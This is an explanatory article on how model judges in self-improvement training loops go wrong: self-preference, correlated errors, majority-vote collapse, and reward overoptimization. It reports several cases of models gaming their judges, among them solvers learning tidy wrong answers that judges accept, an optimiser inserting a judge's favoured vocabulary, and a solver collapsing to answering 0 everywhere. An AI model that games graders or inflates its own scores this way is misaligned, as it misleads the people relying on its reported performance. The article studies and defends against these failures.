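The final judge also matched 80% of the ratings for the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% across all 54. Those 15 were probably the ones that the engineers had rated. If so, the judge matched 12 of the engineers' ratings but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to tuning, which fitted the instructions to those 15 cases. But the other 39 ratings came from a model, and errors in them could explain part of the drop. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs human labels on two separate sets of cases, one for tuning the judge and one for testing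 it.

### Judges that favour their own answers

In many loops the judge is the solver itself or a closely related model, and researchers have repeatedly found that models rate their own answers too highly, though some of their preference for those answers is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and programming questions with known answers. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, the strongest Qwen model was correct about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

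That 86% may not be favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often voted for that answer too. On average, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference they measured when repeating four earlier studies, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

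Some favouritism remained, mostly in larger models. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters showed none, but favouritism was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and 11.9 at 32 billion.

When a model grades its own training data, training rewards a wrong answer whether the judge favoured that answer or the question was too hard for it, so the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. An unrelated judge may remove the favouritism, but it won't help if the question is too hard for that judge too.

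Precise criteria don't solve the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular software tests, then compared their verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the program was its own rather than an unrelated model's. This could be partly because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot, but when the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in most groups. The other judges ranged from no clear effect to a ratio of about 6. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on other models' programs would have badly underestimated how often it passes its own faulty ones.

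The preference extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four model families, none of which graded its own answers. For each family's answers, they compared the related judge's support with that of the other three judges. Every family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. They had first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, which made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look unbiased, but only because Qwen's answers were better overall and Yi's were worse.

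The order of the answers also affected the judge's verdict, which changed in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the two answers in a pair. A test that compares pairs of answers therefore has to show the judge each pair in both orders.

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences through training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those same large models judge the copies against each other. Its preference leakage score measures how much the judges favour the copies trained on their own answers. If each judge picks its own copy in 60% of comparisons and the other copy in 40%, the score is 20%.

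| Training data and judge (GPT-4o and Gemini models) | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model wrote the data and judged | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Closely related models from one company | 8.9% |
| More distantly related models from one company | 2.8% |
| Same model, but students learned only from its choices between answers | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to a self-improvement loop that uses preference training, and its effect is fairly small. The effect also varied between models, with almost none for the pairing of GPT-4o and Llama. Asking a judge whether it recognises its student's work is no safeguard, because the judges did about as well as guessing. A simple classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time.

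### Judges from different makers make similar mistakes

Using a judge from another company avoids favouritism within a model family, but the judges in Zhou's panel came from different families and still accepted many of the same wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a formula like Cohen's kappa. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It also counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that they are the same.

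Nine judges then marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

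In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the overlap. But more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models, which suggests that stronger judges won't necessarily be more independent.

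A unanimous panel of models can be wrong surprisingly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. A third of the pairs were ones on which people disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable minority views.

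Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used the same formula and found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt, though much less than a full independent vote.

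Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge, and the language models also made nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

### What a pass allows

The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results, and the standard has to depend on how accurate the solver is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The table, calculated from those two rates, shows how this judge would perform with different solvers.

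| Solver's true accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Agreement with human labels | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 74% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 96% |

The judge is the same in every row, but a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong when the solver is weaker. At 75%, the judge accepts the right share of answers only because it wrongly accepts as many as it wrongly rejects, and training would still reward every wrong answer it accepted. Lee and colleagues use the two rates to correct a judge's overall pass rate, but this doesn't correct the individual verdicts used in training.

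A pass therefore allows the developer to start training with this judge, on this kind of task, with a solver about as accurate as the one tested. The pass applies only to the exact instructions and output format tested, because moving the reasons ahead of the score changed Wahi's results even though the criteria stayed the same.

Testing the judge before training doesn't cover later rounds. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, weaker models were overrated and stronger ones underrated, because a correct answer got no credit if the marking model had got that question wrong. A frozen judge could likewise start to reject good answers as the solver overtakes it. The solver may also pick up habits that the judge rewards, which a test on its earlier answers can't detect. Each later round needs fresh human labels on the new solver's answers.

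A judge that fails the test may still be usable on some tasks. For example, if its false-positive rate is low on short calculations but high on long proofs, the developer can keep the calculations in the training loop and leave the proofs out until there is an outside check for them.

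## How the judge's mistakes carry from one round to the next

A judge that passes its test before training will still score some answers wrongly, and training uses those scores along with the correct ones. The harm depends more on whether the mistakes are related than on how many there are. Errors that are unrelated from task to task mostly cancel out when an update combines scores from hundreds of tasks, but errors that recur in the same direction on many tasks add up. The solver in the next round then writes more of the answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

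In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) analyzed this difference mathematically and measured it. They wanted to explain why training on majority votes often works nearly as well as training on correct answers, even though many of the votes are wrong. One of them also led the work on R-Zero, which depends on majority votes.

### Why scattered errors cancel

An update is a list of small changes, one for each weight in the model. Like an arrow, it has a size and a direction. Each task contributes its own list of changes, and the update is their sum. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Wilson and colleagues studied, a task's contribution depends on how each answer scored compared with the other answers to the same task, so adding the same amount to all of those scores doesn't change the update.

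Suppose a perfect judge gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and then someone flips each score at random with probability e. On average, a correct answer now scores 1 − e and a wrong one scores e. The difference between them, which was 1, becomes

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If a fraction e of the scores is flipped, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to (1 − 2e) of its size. With 20% of scores flipped, correct answers score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, which leaves 60% of the update, and with half flipped, nothing is left. Shrinkage on its own does little harm, because it has the same effect as a lower learning rate, and many optimisers largely compensate for it.

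The same algebra applies to a judge that errs more in one direction than the other. A correct answer's average score is the true-positive rate and a wrong answer's is the false-positive rate, so the average update is multiplied by the difference between the two rates. Zhou's judge, which accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, would leave 31% of the update. If its mistakes had been scattered, the solver should still have improved, though slowly. Instead, accuracy fell slightly over two rounds while the judge accepted many more answers, which suggests that the mistakes had a pattern and that training reinforced it.

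Random flips also add noise to each update, but the noise matters less in a large batch. If 100 tasks each contribute an error of size 1 in a random direction, the errors combine to a size of about 10, the square root of 100. If the errors all point the same way, they combine to 100. The correct parts of the contributions partly point the same way, since a skill that helps with one maths problem often helps with others. Their total therefore grows faster than the random errors as the batch gets larger.

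Wilson and colleagues put this into a formula. If errors and correct contributions are about the same size, it reduces to

R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here R is the size of the off-course part of the update divided by the size of the correct update. B is the number of tasks in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong label. ρₑ is the average alignment between the errors on two tasks, and ρ_g is the average alignment between two correct contributions. Both are 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The table uses 20% wrong labels and a ρ_g of 0.02, close to the 0.022 that the team measured on one model for tasks where the majority was right.

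| Tasks in the batch | R with scattered errors (ρₑ = 0) | R with shared errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18% | 26% |
| 2,560 | 6% | 21% |
| 25,600 | 2% | 20% |

A larger batch removes nearly all of the deviation that scattered errors cause, but the deviation from shared errors levels off at 20% however large the batch is.

### Same error rate, different direction

To test this, the team recorded how each of a model's answers would change the weights, then recalculated the update for the same answers under different scoring rules. One rule flipped correct scores at random. Another flipped the same share of scores according to length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. The alignment between the expected update and the correct one is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the expected update points away.

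| How the answers were scored | Answers scored wrongly | Alignment with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23% | 0.98 |
| Separate reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

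Sampling error accounts for the values above 1, but the contrast is far too large for it to explain. The 31% figure for random flips is the least certain. A judge with 20% random errors would train the solver in the right direction, while a judge whose 20% errors all favoured short answers would mostly train it to do something else. Both judges could have the same agreement rate or kappa.

Majority voting did well because its errors were scattered. The wrong answer a model prefers on one maths problem has little to do with the wrong answer it prefers on the next. Majority voting's alignment was about 1 on all five models tested. A wrong label had little effect even on its own task. In batches of 64 to 128 tasks, the other tasks caused more than 99% of the change in the model's output on any given task. In one batch, 76 tasks had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made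 correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 tasks.

It is less clear where a language model that reads and grades answers would fall, because Wilson and colleagues didn't test one. The nearest thing in their experiment was the separate reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. Its alignment was slightly but measurably below 1, which is reassuring about the first update. But the test used answers from before training, when the solver had not yet learned what the reward model scores highly. The length rule is probably harsher than a real judge's bias toward long or short answers. Still, judges' known biases, such as favouring length or approving tidy but faulty code, are shared errors, because they can affect any task.

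### Errors that repeat over time

Errors that cancel out within one batch can still build up over many batches. If the solver trains repeatedly on the same tasks with the same wrong labels, each wrong label pushes it in the same direction every time. New tasks and labels make this buildup less likely.

Wilson and colleagues followed one majority-vote run for nine steps and compared the errors at different steps. The errors had an average alignment of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the correct updates and 0.001 for a random score. The errors were therefore nearly unrelated, but they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. The difference hardly matters over nine steps, but the experiment can't show what happens over several hundred.

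Training on correct labels also produced a more accurate final model than training on majority votes. After 20 steps, the team tested both models on 500 maths problems. On single attempts, accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with majority votes and 26 with correct labels. When the team scored only the most common of 64 answers to each problem, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap, so errors within each batch were probably not the cause.

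The training results come from one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with two runs for each kind of label and at most 26 steps. Qwen models are known to improve even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness, so wrong labels may harm them less than they would harm other models.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that models differ greatly in how well they tolerate wrong training labels. In sets of up to 2,048 problems, they replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which probably appeared less often in its earlier training.

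When Llama was trained on maths, the reward followed almost the same curve whatever the share of wrong labels. The model learned to produce the wrong answers about as fast as the right ones, so anyone watching only the reward could not have told when most of the labels were wrong.

### How majority-vote training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran majority-vote training for much longer. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 maths problems 32 times each. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers. When the training problems came from DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems, its accuracy on separate test problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

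The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write a string of nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The reward depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other, so always giving the same answer is an optimal strategy, as Shafayat and colleagues point out. Over a long training run, the model can be expected to find this strategy if it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

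Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Its scores improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper includes two of the model's answers from step 846. In one, the working correctly finds that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, and in the other it reaches the correct formula for a wheel's top speed. The model then gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. Every other attempt at these problems also ended in 0, so both answers earned the full reward.

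At that point, the label on every task is 0 and every label rewards the same habit, so the errors are no longer scattered. Wilson and colleagues' findings are consistent with this because their runs ended before reaching that point. Their 26 steps contained 52 updates, while Shafayat and colleagues' model was still improving after several hundred.

Collapse is common but not universal. Among the ready-made models that Rahman and colleagues tried, only a Qwen model with extra training in mathematics improved steadily when trained on majority votes. A small Llama model also improved after training on written-out reasoning, and it improved most when it had also been trained on extra mathematical text. Shafayat and colleagues suspected that hard problems bring collapse on sooner, because a model can learn to give consistent answers more easily than it can learn to solve them. When they trained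 on only the third of DAPO where the model's answers agreed most often, the model was still improving after three passes through the data. R-Zero's filter instead discards the problems on which the solver's answers agree most, and the share of correct labels fell in each round.

A model that trains on its own output can also lose variety without any wrong labels. This is usually called model collapse, and researchers mostly study it in models that learn to copy text written by earlier models. Anything an earlier model rarely wrote appears even more rarely in the next model's training data, and may eventually disappear. Mixing in human data and checking the generated text both help. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far those findings apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores. Some narrowing does occur there. In Wilson and colleagues' run with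 correct labels, the most common answer's share of the vote rose from 38% to 55% in 26 steps, but the share of tasks on which that answer was right rose only from 34% to 37%.

### Labels that cannot follow the solver

The solver can learn to give the same answer to every question because the majority vote among its own answers sets the labels. If the labels come from an earlier version of the model, answering 0 every time earns almost no reward. Shafayat and colleagues tried this by collecting all the majority votes from the original model before training. Training stayed stable, and the results were about as good as with constantly updated votes.

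Old labels have drawbacks, however. At step 20 of Wilson and colleagues' run, 33% of the original model's labels were correct, compared with 35% of current labels. But the old labels produced only 63% of the correct update, while current labels produced 98%. Using old labels also repeats the original model's mistakes for as long as training continues.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in *Co-rewarding*. In one version of their method, the labels come from a second copy of the model, whose weights slowly follow the solver's. In another, the majority answer to a reworded question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. Both versions trained without collapsing. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 53.5% on one set of contest problems when trained on the slow copy's labels, against 49.1% with ordinary majority voting and 54.2% with correct labels. On a harder contest, training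 on the slow copy's labels gave a slightly lower score than ordinary voting.

Both versions still reward agreement. A model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 when the questions are reworded, and a slow copy of the solver eventually starts answering 0 too. The changes make collapse harder to reach, which may be enough for a short run, but a long run still needs an outside check.

### A loop whose labels improved

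The labels a model makes for itself don't always get worse from round to round. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested EasyRL, a method that starts with 2,000 fairly easy maths problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones without. The model first trains on the easy problems. It then answers each hard problem twice and accepts the answer as a label if both attempts agree. For some of the others, it reviews its conflicting answers and chooses one, and it leaves the most uncertain problems for the next round. In each round, the model trains on the new labels together with the 2,000 known answers.

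The researchers checked the labels against the correct answers to the hard problems. In the table, "all" means the full set of hard problems, and "left over" means the harder ones that earlier rounds had not used.

| Round | 1.5B model, all | 1.5B model, left over | 7B model, all | 7B model, left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.9% | – | 41.1% | – |
| 2 | 37.1% | 24.7% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 13.8% | 46.5% | 14.1% |

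EasyRL's model became better at labelling the full set of problems, but its labels for the remaining unlabelled problems, which were the hardest for it, became much worse. This helps explain the apparent conflict with R-Zero, where label accuracy fell as each round brought new, harder questions, which are more like EasyRL's remaining problems than its full set. Label accuracy can therefore rise or fall in the same loop, depending on which tasks are included in the measurement.

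The smaller model's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 37.1 after the first round to 40.3 after the third, despite the poor labels on the leftovers. It was 40.4 after the fourth round and 39.5 after the fifth. The researchers attribute this levelling-off to accumulated errors in the labels. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the small decline may be due to chance.

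EasyRL keeps 2,000 correct answers in the training data throughout, so its loop has an outside check. These answers probably help to prevent collapse, since a model that answered 0 to everything would fail nearly all of them. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, but skipping the first stage of training on known answers lowered the final average by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 3.5 for the larger one.

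### How one wrong label deleted a rule

Averaging offers little protection in a loop that rewrites a model's instructions instead of its weights. In Wahi's contract-review system, the fault that recorded some violations as "no violation" mislabeled an agreement that lacked tax clauses required in its jurisdiction. The reviewing model correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge compared this report with the stored label and marked it as a false alarm.

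Another model, the optimiser, was meant to read such failures and rewrite the reviewer's instructions to prevent them. It identified the correct warning as the problem and deleted the tax-compliance rules. The reviewer's score rose because it agreed with the wrong label, but it had become worse at reviewing contracts.

In an update to the weights, one wrong label is only one of hundreds that affect the result. Here, a single mistaken case changed a rule that applied to every contract. The fault also skewed the labels in one direction, because it could hide violations but not create false ones. Faults in the software that produces labels often follow a fixed rule like this, which makes them more dangerous in training than the same number of careless human errors.

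In this case, the judge applied the label it had and the optimiser worked as intended, so no model had to find a weakness in the judge. A solver can also learn to persuade a judge whose labels and instructions are sound, and that problem requires different tests.

### What to log each round

The loop's average score can't be used to detect an error that the judge and solver share, because the score rises when the solver learns to repeat that error. The developer needs to save records that show where the mistakes occur and whether they are growing.

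| Record for each round | Possible sign of a shared error | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers accepted, and share correct on a labelled holdout | Acceptance rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Yes |
| Most common final answers across different tasks | One answer spreads to unrelated tasks | No |
| Drift of the solver's output from the original model's | A sudden jump, especially if the reward jumps too | No |
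| Judge's mistakes by answer length, topic and format | Mistakes concentrate in one group | Yes |
| Label accuracy on a fixed set of tasks and on newly used tasks | Accuracy falls on the new tasks, even if it rises on the fixed set | Yes |
| Source of each label, with the versions of the judge and the labelling software | Mistakes begin after a particular change | Only to confirm the mistakes |
| Cases behind each change to a model's instructions | A rule disappears because of a few doubtful labels | Only to check those labels |

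The holdout can be fairly small. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and accuracy on those was enough to choose a stopping point close to peak accuracy on the other test sets. A growing gap between reward and accuracy can also be an early warning. In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, the gap grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in 20 steps, but it stayed at 9 or 10 in the run with correct labels.

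Rising agreement among the solver's answers is weak evidence of a collapse unless accuracy is known, because agreement also rose when the labels were correct. Varied answers don't prove that training is going well either. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's solutions to maths problems stayed more varied than Qwen's, even though Llama improved less. Much of Llama's reasoning also did not support its final answers.

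Two judges can both accept 20% of wrong answers but make different kinds of mistakes, and grouping the mistakes can show the difference. If one judge accepts about 20% of both short and long wrong answers, length is probably not the problem. If the other accepts 35% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones, training will favour short wrong answers. Grouping only shows patterns that someone thought to look for, which is another reason to read the wrongly accepted answers.

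A developer with access to the model's weights can test for unknown patterns by repeating Wilson and colleagues' measurement. The developer takes a few hundred tasks with known answers, calculates the update once from the judge's scores and once from the correct ones, and compares their directions. With 164 tasks, the team could estimate the alignment of majority voting to within about four percentage points. The solver must get some attempts right and some wrong on each task, because other tasks contribute nothing to the correct update. The developer should repeat the measurement each round with the current solver's answers, since a judge that was harmless at the start may favour something the solver learned to write later.

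## Detecting that the model has learned to please the judge

When a solver learns to please its judge, the judge accepts more of its answers, but no more of them are correct. Someone who sees only the judge's grades can't distinguish this from real improvement. Zhou could tell the two apart when he trained Qwen3-4B on its own grades for GSM8K problems, because he used the correct answers only to audit the result and never in prompts or training.

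### What the hidden answer key revealed

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded every answer from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to grade strictly and to solve each problem independently. Grades of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. When the model accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a preference pair for DPO. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 separate questions.

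The pass rate, or share of answers accepted, had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy was still near 20%. These figures are averages of three runs that differed only in random seed and had closely matching results. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, the grader might simply have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy,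 shorter on average than before, and contained arithmetic errors.

A control run used the same questions and training method, but the answer key decided which answer in each pair was better. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge–truth gap moved by less than one. The judge's verdicts, not DPO alone, therefore caused the inflation. The control's small gain also means that two rounds of this training could improve the model's accuracy only slightly, even with perfect labels.

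Zhou then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, using five random seeds. The pass rate started at about 65% and accuracy at 24%. In three runs, the pass rate climbed to between 81% and 86% while accuracy stayed where it was. In the other two, the pass rate ended at 60% and 64%, with no sign of inflation. A developer who had tried only one of those two seeds would have wrongly concluded that the setup was safe.

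### How large the gap can get

The gap depends on the solver's accuracy and on the judge's two kinds of error. Call the accuracy a, the false-positive rate f, and the share of correct answers that the judge rejects m (the false-negative rate, or one minus the true-positive rate). The judge accepts a(1 − m) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f of them wrongly, so

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

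Subtracting the accuracy a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am

In one of the Qwen runs, accuracy after training was about 0.20. The judge hardly distinguished between correct and wrong answers, accepting 96.5% of the correct ones and 90.6% of the wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore 0.92, and the gap between it and accuracy was 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or 0.72. Nearly all of this gap came from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

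Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be less than 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. Zhou's experiments show how close to that limit training can push the gap.

| Solver and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
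| Qwen3-4B, varied GSM8K problems, full reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | not reported |

The two large gaps come from runs in which the model couldn't work through the problem first, and few developers would train a model on arithmetic that way. When the model could reason in full, the gap after training was 9 to 13 points.

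Accuracy can also be low because the tasks are hard. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and as its own judge it accepted 45% of its wrong programs. The gap was already 28 points before any training. A loop like this counts as exposed under the formula, although Zhou did not train the model on those verdicts.

A judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In the third row of the table, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so moving that loop to harder tasks could produce a much larger gap.

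An initially strict judge is not much comfort either. Zhou suggests ranking loops by risk before training, by multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. For four sizes of Qwen3, the published rates give these products:

| Model | Wrong answers accepted before training | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67% | 0.55 | 64 points |
| 4B | 65% | 0.45 | 61 points |
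| 8B | 44% | 0.30 | 62 points |
| 14B | 61% | 0.35 | 53 points |

The 8B model had the strictest judge and the lowest risk score but ended with the second-largest gap. The score does better at separating loops with large gaps from loops with small ones. The share of wrong answers seems at least as useful for judging how exposed a loop is.

### Choosing the judge's favourite

This effect can occur without training. Many systems generate several answers and keep the one a judge scores highest, which researchers call best-of-n selection. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write and judge 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then ran hidden tests on the program it chose for each problem.

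The judge's pass rate was 20 points above the share of programs that passed the tests when there was one program per problem, and 59 points above it when there were 16 to choose from. The share of chosen programs that really worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

Suppose the solver samples 16 programs for a problem it can't solve, and the judge accepts each wrong program with a probability of 45%. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that the judge would reject all 16 would be 0.55¹⁶, or less than 1 in 10,000. Sampling more programs makes the judge more likely to accept a wrong one. It also makes the solver more likely to produce a correct one, but that helps only if the judge can distinguish it from the wrong ones.

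A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the difference to 38 points on the same programs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the result depended almost entirely on how Zhou worded the instructions. The pass rate for the chosen programs was 11 points below the share that worked under strict wording and 72 points above it under lenient wording.

In many self-improvement loops, the developer samples several answers and trains only on the judge's favourite. If the developer keeps one answer out of 16 this way, the judge's scores for the training data are already inflated before the first update.

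### Copying the judge's vocabulary

Rewriting a model's instructions can have the same result. In Wahi's document-review system, one judge decided whether a reviewing model's reasons for a finding matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser that rewrote the reviewing model's instructions found that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so it instructed the model to begin every explanation with a set passage full of them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

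The score more than tripled without any improvement in the reviewing, though the test sets that scored reasons had only 9 to 19 documents each, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The starting figure may also have been too low. Wahi describes this kind of judge failing a correct explanation because it lacked the expected phrase, so some of the new passes may have gone to explanations that were already correct.

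This case was easy to diagnose because anyone who read the new instructions could see the added passage. If the same habit had formed in the model's weights, someone would have had to notice it in the answers.

### The peak and the fall

Before language models became judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. When they optimised language models against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

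They described the curve in terms of d, the square root of a standard measure (KL divergence) of how far the optimised model's output has moved from the original's. For best-of-n selection, the true score changes by

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

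If a proxy differed from the truth only by simple random noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall. True quality did fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else was involved. This fits the difference between scattered and shared errors in training updates. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point didn't improve the trade-off, and had much the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier.

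Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this kind of law to include the amount of preference data behind the proxy. Other recent work finds the same curve when the proxy is a language model grading answers against written criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Claude's score had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's had reached 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

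A decline isn't inevitable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one solver with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. On an outside medical benchmark, the first solver peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The second was still improving when training ended. Optimising against a flawed judge can also be harmless. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same bonus to every answer, which makes its scores too high but leaves its ranking correct.

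A judge's accuracy in a test before training does not always predict how well it will work during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter model as the reference. One judge, trained to reason before its verdict, agreed with the reference on 83% of a fixed set of story pairs, compared with 60% for the same judge without that training. The story-writing model trained with the more accurate judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, by which point the one trained with the less accurate judge was at 542. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 300-point lead normally means winning about 85% of comparisons.

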